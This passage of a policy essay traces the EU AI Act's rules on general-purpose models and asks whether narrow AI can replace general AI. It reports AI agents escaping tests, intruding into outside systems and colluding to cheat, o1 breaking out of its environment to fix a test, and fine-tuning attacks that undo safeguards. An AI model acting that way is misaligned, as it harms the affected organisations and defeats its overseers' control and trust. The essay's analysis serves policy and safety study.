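Alex Engler, then a fellow at Brookings, thought the Council's approach wouldn't work. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022), he argued that a developer can improve a model in general but can't guarantee that it will be accurate and unbiased in each customer's product. He proposed that anyone selling a model for a high-risk use should have to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. A recruiter, for example, could then test the model freely, alter it, and take full legal responsibility for the result. A game studio, whose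 use isn't high-risk, could keep using the model over the internet. Legislators wouldn't have to define general-purpose AI, because the rule would apply to any ready-trained model in a high-risk use.

Engler's plan would have given the recruiter far more information than any of the Council's texts. But a small firm might not know what to do with a model's weights, and each additional copy could be stolen. Engler conceded that his plan would not reduce harms from the spread of models, such as deepfakes and disinformation, and would probably make them "mildly worse". That may have been acceptable in 2022, but the harm would be much greater with a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra.

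### The researchers' warning and Parliament's answer

In a brief in April 2023, a group of researchers urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. The group included Timnit Gebru, known for her work on bias in facial recognition, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief. *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) summarises its argument that general-purpose models carry risks companies can't effectively reduce at the application stage, so the law should cover the whole process, beginning with the developer's choice of data and design. The brief also opposed letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer, which the Council's text of May 2022 would have allowed.

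Mehtab Khan, one of the researchers, gave the example of software that imitates musicians, who receive no payment. A regulator could examine where the developer got its recordings and what the licences allowed. A rule on applications would come too late, because the developer makes those choices before any application exists.

Engler and the researchers agreed that customers knew too little about the models they were using. Engler's remedy was to give customers the model and all of the responsibility. The researchers thought that customers would still lack the resources to deal with every risk, and that developers should remain responsible for their own decisions.

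Parliament largely sided with the researchers. On 14 June 2023 it adopted a position that placed duties on the developers of all foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, check their data for bias, save energy and register each model in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used.

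Boine and Rolnick considered this a clear improvement but thought parts of it were unachievable. For example, developers had to ensure an appropriate level of "predictability", although nobody can test every input in every setting or trace exactly how a neural network reaches an answer. They also saw a problem with letting companies assess their own risks. If two companies built very similar models and only one admitted that its model was dangerous, that company would probably reach the market later, so the rule would favour the company that was less concerned about risk.

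### The November 2023 paper and the compromise

Negotiations between Parliament and the Council nearly failed over these duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules on foundation models. They argued that the Act should regulate applications because the risks lay there rather than in the technology. Under their proposal, developers would publish "model cards" describing what their models could do and follow codes of conduct, at first without any sanctions for breaking them.

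The three governments had a commercial interest in this position, since the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with OpenAI. They also needed only one ally to block the law in the Council, because they represented about 47% of the EU's population, and four countries with more than 35% can block a law. But their argument didn't solve the problem of the three customers. A model card might tell the recruiter what the developer chose to disclose, and the recruiter would have no remedy if the card was wrong.

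Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December. All developers of general-purpose models would have modest duties, mostly to provide information, and only developers of the most advanced models would also have to assess and reduce risks. The threshold was 10^25 operations of training compute. At the time, probably only GPT-4 and Google's largest Gemini model exceeded it, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have only the lighter duties. The codes of conduct became a code of practice, backed by binding duties. The Act appeared in the EU's official journal on 12 July 2024.

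### What developers must do now

Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is among the most advanced.

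The recruiter in the example now has a right to some of the information Engler wanted it to have, but not to the model itself. If it turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, it becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, much as the Council proposed in 2021. It still can't check for itself whether the training data suited its applicants.

The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. A model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which it is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations (activeMind.legal). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's abilities don't present a systemic risk (Technology's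 Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also classify a smaller model this way if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and it can change the threshold.

Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties don't depend on what customers do with the model, so they address the theft of model weights, which a law on applications would miss. But a specialised model of virus genomes, however dangerous, probably falls outside the whole chapter because it isn't general-purpose.

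The table shows the main parts of the Act as they affect the developer and its three customers.

| Part of the Act | Who has duties in the example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden practices | Nobody | February 2025, with one more ban from December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | The developer | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Disclosure to users | The studio, if players might take a character for a real person | August 2026 |
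| Listed high-risk uses | The recruiter and its software supplier | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | The maker of the hospital's diagnostic tool | August 2028 |

### The code of practice

The Act states the duties on advanced models in a few lines, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. The code was published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

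The safety chapter requires signatories to decide in advance how much risk they will accept from a model, and not to proceed if the risk exceeds that level. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the chapter's commitment to give named parts of the company four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and checking that the arrangements work. Those parts must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements for how companies organise themselves resemble the bank-style supervision that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, although a model still triggers the legal duties.

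Signing the code doesn't give a company complete legal security. Under the Act, regulators presume that a company complies if it follows a formal European standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that signing the code doesn't create this presumption and that the Commission hadn't yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

### Testing accidents and the limits of product law

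On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require safety measures and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

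On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies gave the office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

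It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models that aren't yet on the market, and a separate clause exempts research and testing before that point. The Commission says the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation" and says there is no consensus on how the office's powers apply to unreleased models (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

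The Commission's reading is plausible for a model that the developer later sells, because the Act requires risk assessment and a company can hardly assess a model's risks without looking at how it behaved in development. The reading is much harder to defend for a research model that the company never meant to release, like those involved in OpenAI's trouble in May and June. The testing exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI never intended its agents to leave the laboratory.

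The reporting duty raises the same problem. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't filed a report that the Act required. If the courts agree that OpenAI had to file one, the exemption is narrower than it appears.

Even if the Act applies, the office's strongest powers suit products better than experiments. A Commission spokesman told companies in September to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a recall has no effect on a model that no customer has. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggests measures such as cutting off models' internet access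 until the company has fixed the problem. These would be more useful because they would change how the company runs its tests.

### Why the rules on uses came last

The rules on the listed high-risk uses were supposed to apply from August 2026, and those on AI in regulated products from August 2027. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the first set to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards explaining what the requirements meant in practice. According to the European Parliament's briefing, they had published only one of them by October 2026.

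National governments were late too. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for market supervision, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. The postponement won't help unless somebody uses the time to fix the rules. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and leave the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

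This is evidence that regulating uses takes more work than its supporters sometimes suggest. A single office can supervise the few companies that build the most advanced models, but rules on uses apply to thousands of hospitals, employers, banks and schools, and somebody has to decide what accuracy or human oversight means in each setting. The comparison is a little unfair to the use-based rules, however. The duties on models were easier to introduce partly because they are vaguer, and the AI Office has only begun to find out whether it can enforce them.

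The delay also means that the high-risk rules haven't yet helped any rejected applicant, so Europe can't yet show whether they protect people. The drafting history is better evidence, and it counts against regulating uses alone. The Council tried making customers responsible, then developers, then developers at some later date, but no version gave every duty to someone who could carry it out.

### Forbidden practices and permitted capabilities

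The Act now bans nine practices, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*. They include expanded versions of the original four, as well as predicting that a person will commit a crime, indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database, and using biometric data to deduce protected characteristics. The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

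Most of these bans depend on the setting. An employer may not use a camera to read its staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use the same software on its customers to choose which advertisements to show them, but it must post a notice, as Yicai explains. The ban on sexual images comes closest to restricting a capability, because it refers to what a system produces, but that capability is narrow and investigators can recognise the result.

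The Act does not forbid companies from building human-level AI or superintelligence. A developer would have the same duties for a model trained with 10^27 operations as for one trained with 2 × 10^25, and a developer that met them could lawfully sell the larger model. The closest thing to a general limit on capability is in the code of practice, where each signatory sets its own level of unacceptable risk. The AI Office could order a dangerous model off the market, but it would judge each model individually, after the developer had built it.

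The Act's history provides little evidence about whether a ban on development would work, because European officials haven't had to define a forbidden level of capability, prove in court that a model exceeded it or search for secret training runs. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that he would rather have clearer rules and fines large enough to discourage irresponsible companies than a ban on research.

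## Whether useful narrow AI can be had without general-purpose AI

Casar has said that his bill would leave room for medical breakthroughs, and Aguirre would let developers keep building systems that lack one of his three traits. People who want to regulate applications similarly assume that a law would remove a harmful use and leave the useful ones alone. Whether useful abilities can be separated from dangerous ones is partly an engineering question, and researchers have begun to test it by building narrow models and by trying to remove particular skills or knowledge from general ones.

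Narrow programs already do some jobs best. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, and chess engines beat every person and every chatbot. In programming and mathematics, though, the best models are general ones that also know about Roman history and home cooking. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) says that the most competent system in any field is now a general one, which is too strong for proteins and chess. One likely reason the fields differ is that a protein predictor always answers the same kind of question and can learn from a large database of measured structures, while a programmer may be asked for software about payroll, bridges or bird migration.

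### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler pictured superintelligence as a large collection of AI services, whereas earlier writers had imagined a single machine that improved itself and pursued a goal. Each service would do a bounded task with a set amount of time and computing power, and stop when it had delivered the result. Together, the services could do everything people want from a general-purpose agent, including developing new services, but none would need an open-ended goal.

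Drexler's main example is translation. A good translator of chemistry textbooks has to know chemistry, and a translator of novels has to know a lot about people. Developers could give a translation system more knowledge than any person has, and it would still only turn one text into another. Limiting its task would make it safe without limiting its knowledge.

Drexler applies the same idea to medicine in reply to an example by Nate Soares, in which somebody tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer and the instruction does not rule out kidnapping people for experiments. He answers that nobody would organise cancer research as one task for one machine. Separate systems would model cells, carry out experiments and compare research proposals, while doctors, patients and regulators would keep their present powers to refuse.

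This plan is hard to reconcile with most of the proposed bans. An AI translator with knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would need the broad training that a limit on computing power restricts. Drexler also expects AI to gradually take over the development of AI, with people setting aims and monitoring the work from outside instead of approving each stage. ControlAI's draft bill would make much of that a crime, and Casar's "skinny bill" also targets it.

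Since 2019, the industry has also taken a different route, building many products on the same general model. A translation service and a coding assistant may look separate to customers but run on one such model, so a law that removed the model would remove both.

Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that can build other AI systems would make dangerous agents easier to build, and he thinks somebody will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it. He also worries that interacting services might start to behave like an agent. One of his remedies is to have independent, diverse systems check each other. But a developer can easily fail to keep systems independent, as happened in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents used a shared message board to help each other cheat.

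### Why tools might lose to agents

In this debate, a tool is an AI system that gives information and leaves any action to people. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as an example. It works out good routes and displays them, and the driver decides which to take. An agent would work out the best route and then drive it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, who publishes as Gwern, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep replacing tools with agents. Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up:

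overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that the part used to take and s is how many times faster it has become. Suppose a person who checks an AI system's decisions takes half the total time. However fast the AI becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person.

The person may also stop being useful. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, more and more games were decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

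Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. A medical trial of fixed size treats every planned patient even if the answer is obvious halfway through, while an adaptive trial can stop early and spend the money on another question. A model gains in the same way when it chooses which examples to study or how long to work on a problem. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has learned when acting doesn't help. The success of reasoning models since o1 supports this argument, because developers used reinforcement learning to train them to choose their own steps towards an answer.

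Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page on their book's website, arguing that developers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training a model to be effective also makes it more driven. They cite a case in which o1 broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test.

Gwern's argument is strong against voluntary restraint, since a company that kept to tools would lose customers to one that didn't. It is weaker against a law that binds everybody, because tools wouldn't have to compete with agents that nobody may sell. Gwern accepts that regulation could slow the adoption of agents but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. A ban would therefore be harder to enforce the more agents outperform tools, because a company or a government would gain more by cheating.

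The argument is also about autonomy rather than generality, so a ban on general systems could still allow many of the agents Gwern has in mind, such as self-driving cars.

### A general predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have broad knowledge and high intelligence but no goals, and could only output probabilities. They think an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act.

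It would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the observed data, D, and gives each theory, T, a weight. An inference machine then takes a question, X, and a possible answer, Y, and averages what all the theories predict:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and less if it takes longer to state. Each extra bit of length halves its starting weight, so a theory that is ten bits longer starts with 1/1,024 as much. Bengio and colleagues expect this penalty to work against any theory with a hidden agenda, because the agenda would add bits without improving the fit.

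Suppose two theories about a new drug explain the data equally well and are equally long. One implies a 40% risk of liver damage and the other a 2% risk. The Scientist AI should give 21%, the average of the two. A network trained in the usual way might settle on one theory and give 2% with high confidence.

The system should also distinguish between somebody having written a sentence and the sentence being true. A language model learns mostly to predict what people would write, including their mistakes and lies. The Scientist AI would treat a claim in its data as something to explain, and the explanation might be that the claim is true or that the writer had other motives for making it.

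It could plan research without aiming for any particular result. For each possible experiment, it would estimate how much the outcome would reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right. If two theories are equally likely, and one predicts a positive result 90% of the time and the other 10%, the experiment would remove an average of about 0.53 of the one bit of uncertainty between them. If both theories predicted a positive result half the time, the experiment would remove none. People would carry out the experiments and could refuse any that looked dangerous.

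Nobody has yet shown that this design works at the scale of today's leading models. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, with much smaller networks. In July 2026 the non-profit LawZero released a formal safety case for the design (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team that Bengio led, argues mathematically that such a predictor can forecast what agents will do without being an agent itself.

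The paper's guarantees cover goals that arise inside the predictor, but they don't prevent anyone from building the predictor into an agent. As the 2025 proposal describes, a program could repeatedly query the predictor about what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer and include the result in the next query. Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of the predictor check each answer and withhold dangerous ones. That could work on a company's own servers, but someone who stole the weights could leave out the check. The researchers concede that laws and treaties are needed as well as technical measures.

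Whether a ban would cover a Scientist AI also depends on the ban's wording. Aguirre's definition would probably permit one, because a Scientist AI has almost no autonomy. The American bill compares AI with humans, so it would cover a Scientist AI once the system answered questions better than people in most domains. The bill's list of precursors might cover it sooner, because Bengio and colleagues warn that somebody could use it to design biological weapons.

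### Whether a narrow skill needs broad training

A developer who wants to avoid general models altogether can train a narrow one from scratch. Michaud and colleagues used an artificial puzzle to test whether this sometimes fails because a network has to learn other things first. Each example contained 64 random bits (zeros and ones) and four switches, each assigned its own group of four bits. If one switch was on, the network had to say whether that switch's group held an odd or even number of ones. If all four were on, it had to do this for all 16 bits together.

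The 16-bit task is very hard to learn directly but easy to learn by building on the smaller tasks. A network that can already classify each group as odd or even only has to check whether an odd number of the groups are odd.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four easy tasks and the hard one. The hard task was learned by 27 of them within two billion examples, typically after no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task learned it within two billion examples. Networks with two hidden layers learned the mix much faster than those with one, which fits the idea that the early layer solves the easy tasks and the later one combines the answers.

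If planning a laboratory experiment depends in the same way on reading, arithmetic and ordinary chemistry, then a law against broad training would also stop people from building a good narrow planner. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real work. They point out that developers don't have to train self-driving cars on a huge library of text. The experiment shows that some narrow skills need broader training, but it doesn't identify which useful skills do.

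### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

The alternative is to start from a general model and keep only the part needed for a particular task, a method called pruning. An engineer removes each neuron in turn, measures how much worse the network gets at the task, and then deletes the neurons that mattered least. This is difficult because different skills can share neurons.

In the puzzle networks, the skills often overlapped. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate hard tasks, then pruned them as far as they could while keeping the skill for one task. With a little more training, they could often recover part of the unwanted skill. How much they recovered depended on the random numbers the network started with.

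They got a cleaner result by training the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty on every neuron still in use. The training algorithm then minimises

error + λ × Σ √(sum of the squares of one neuron's weights)

where Σ adds up all the neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm can lower this total by shrinking all the weights of an unneeded neuron towards zero. After this treatment, Michaud and colleagues could prune the network much harder, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

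They then tried more natural tasks. They started with a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy and tried to get a small one that recognised only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning could reliably produce a network with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, compared with 2,400 in the original.

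Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and trained the rest on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the result predicted Python better than a model trained from scratch or one trained on the outputs of a larger Llama. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model apparently doesn't store its knowledge of Python in a separate place. The method produces an efficient specialized model, but the researchers didn't check what else the pruned models could still do, so we don't know whether they are safe.

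These results suggest that narrow AI depends partly on general AI. If the cheapest way to make a good narrow model is to cut down a general one, someone has to train the general one first. Under a ban on new general models, the many open-weight models that people have already copied could serve as starting points for years, but the narrow models made from them would inherit their limits.

How good narrow systems could become depends on what general models' intelligence consists of, which nobody knows. If it is a large collection of separate skills, engineers should eventually be able to extract the ones they want. If it comes mainly from one method of reasoning applied to everything, Michaud and colleagues think it could be hard to make narrow systems as strong as general ones.

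### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept the model general but filtered its training data to try to stop it from learning one dangerous subject, biology that might help somebody make a weapon. They used harmless questions about related techniques to measure how much a model had learned. ControlAI's draft would let the home secretary prescribe this kind of data filtering as a precaution.

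O'Brien and colleagues first had a language model draw up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software accepted any training document that contained fewer than two of the terms, which let through about 92% of the main training data. A small classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training, could then check the rest and keep documents about ordinary biology. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

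O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. A model that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original four-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

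The filtering also held up under further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and the models still resisted learning it. Other safeguards for open-weight models had usually failed within several hundred steps. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous material, but it didn't restore what the filter had removed.

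A determined attacker could still train for more than 10,000 steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and, by the usual formula, roughly 1.3 × 10^19 operations. That is about a thousandth of the level at which Scher and colleagues' treaty would require approval, so a limit on computing power wouldn't stop it. Good training material might be harder to get than chips. The test and its documents reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create, and real weapons knowledge would be harder to collect.

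Filtering fails if somebody gives the model the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when shown the abstract that contained each answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. A filtered agent with a search engine could therefore look up much of what it hadn't learned, though its user could search for the same pages without it.

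A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to give a trusted vaccine laboratory a capability that the public version lacks, by letting only that laboratory use a restricted library.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to manipulate. Hacking probably falls between the two. A filter could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but a model that understands ordinary software well could rediscover many of them. The experiments also used small models that only answered questions, so they are weak evidence about a leading model that can run its own experiments.

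### A drug-discovery tool under a ban

A company that wants an antibiotic to block a particular bacterial enzyme can use a protein predictor to see the enzyme's likely shape and where a small molecule might attach. Its chemists still have to choose the enzyme, design the experiments and interpret the results.

A general model could take over much of that work by reading the literature, suggesting an enzyme, planning the experiments, sending instructions to laboratory robots and revising the plan when the results arrived. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, describes systems that already run this loop, but calls them "early shoots". *The AI Scientist* (2026), from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, describes a system that used general models for every stage of a research project, from the idea to the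 paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of a major AI conference in 2025.

That paper was about machine learning, so the system did the kind of automated research that ControlAI's draft forbids. A drug company could lawfully use similar software under the draft, because the offence covers only research on AI. The table compares the treaty and the two bills.

| Tool | Scher and colleagues' treaty | American bill | ControlAI's draft |
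|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | Legal, with approval above 10^22 operations and an exemption above 10^24 | Legal unless it could help design a weapon | Legal |
| General planner already in use | Legal, with a limit on further training | Illegal if it has any listed precursor trait | Legal, barring an emergency order |
| New and stronger general planner | Illegal above 10^24 operations without an exemption | Illegal if it has any listed precursor trait | An offence if the developer meant to improve a dangerous skill, or was reckless about it |
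| Large Scientist AI | Illegal above 10^24 operations without an exemption | Probably illegal | Probably legal while it can't act independently |

The protein predictor is the safest of the four from a ban, but even it could need an exemption from officials. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train, so it would have needed an exemption under the treaty. A law that simply banned general-purpose AI might also cover AlphaFold 3, depending on how the law defined the term.

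Losing the general planner might delay new drugs less than it seems, because of the slow steps Gwern describes. In a made-up example, if a drug takes 12 years to develop and the research before human trials takes three of them, a planner that did that research instantly would still leave nine years. Human trials take years, and no planner can make patients recover faster. The larger loss could be in choosing which drugs to test. If a planner raised the success rate in trials from one candidate in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. Bostrom's calculation counts delays to this kind of benefit as lives lost.

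The company could recover some of this with narrow tools. One program could predict shapes, another could estimate which molecules are poisonous, and a small version of the Scientist AI, trained only on the relevant biology, could rank experiments by how much they would reveal. Bengio and colleagues think such tools may be enough for most research for now, because most projects stay within one field. Chemists would have to connect the tools and notice when a result in one field mattered in another, and a general model's main advantage is in that work.

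A well-drafted ban would therefore preserve most of the benefits of AI in areas with a fixed kind of question and plenty of specialised data, such as predicting protein shapes, reading scans and driving cars. It could also leave today's general models in use, as the treaty and the British draft mostly would, so people could keep the translation and programming help they already have. They would lose most of the further improvement in work that moves between fields, such as writing unfamiliar software, tutoring in any subject or running a research programme. Specialised models made from general ones could keep improving for a while, until developers had got what they could from the last general models trained before the ban.
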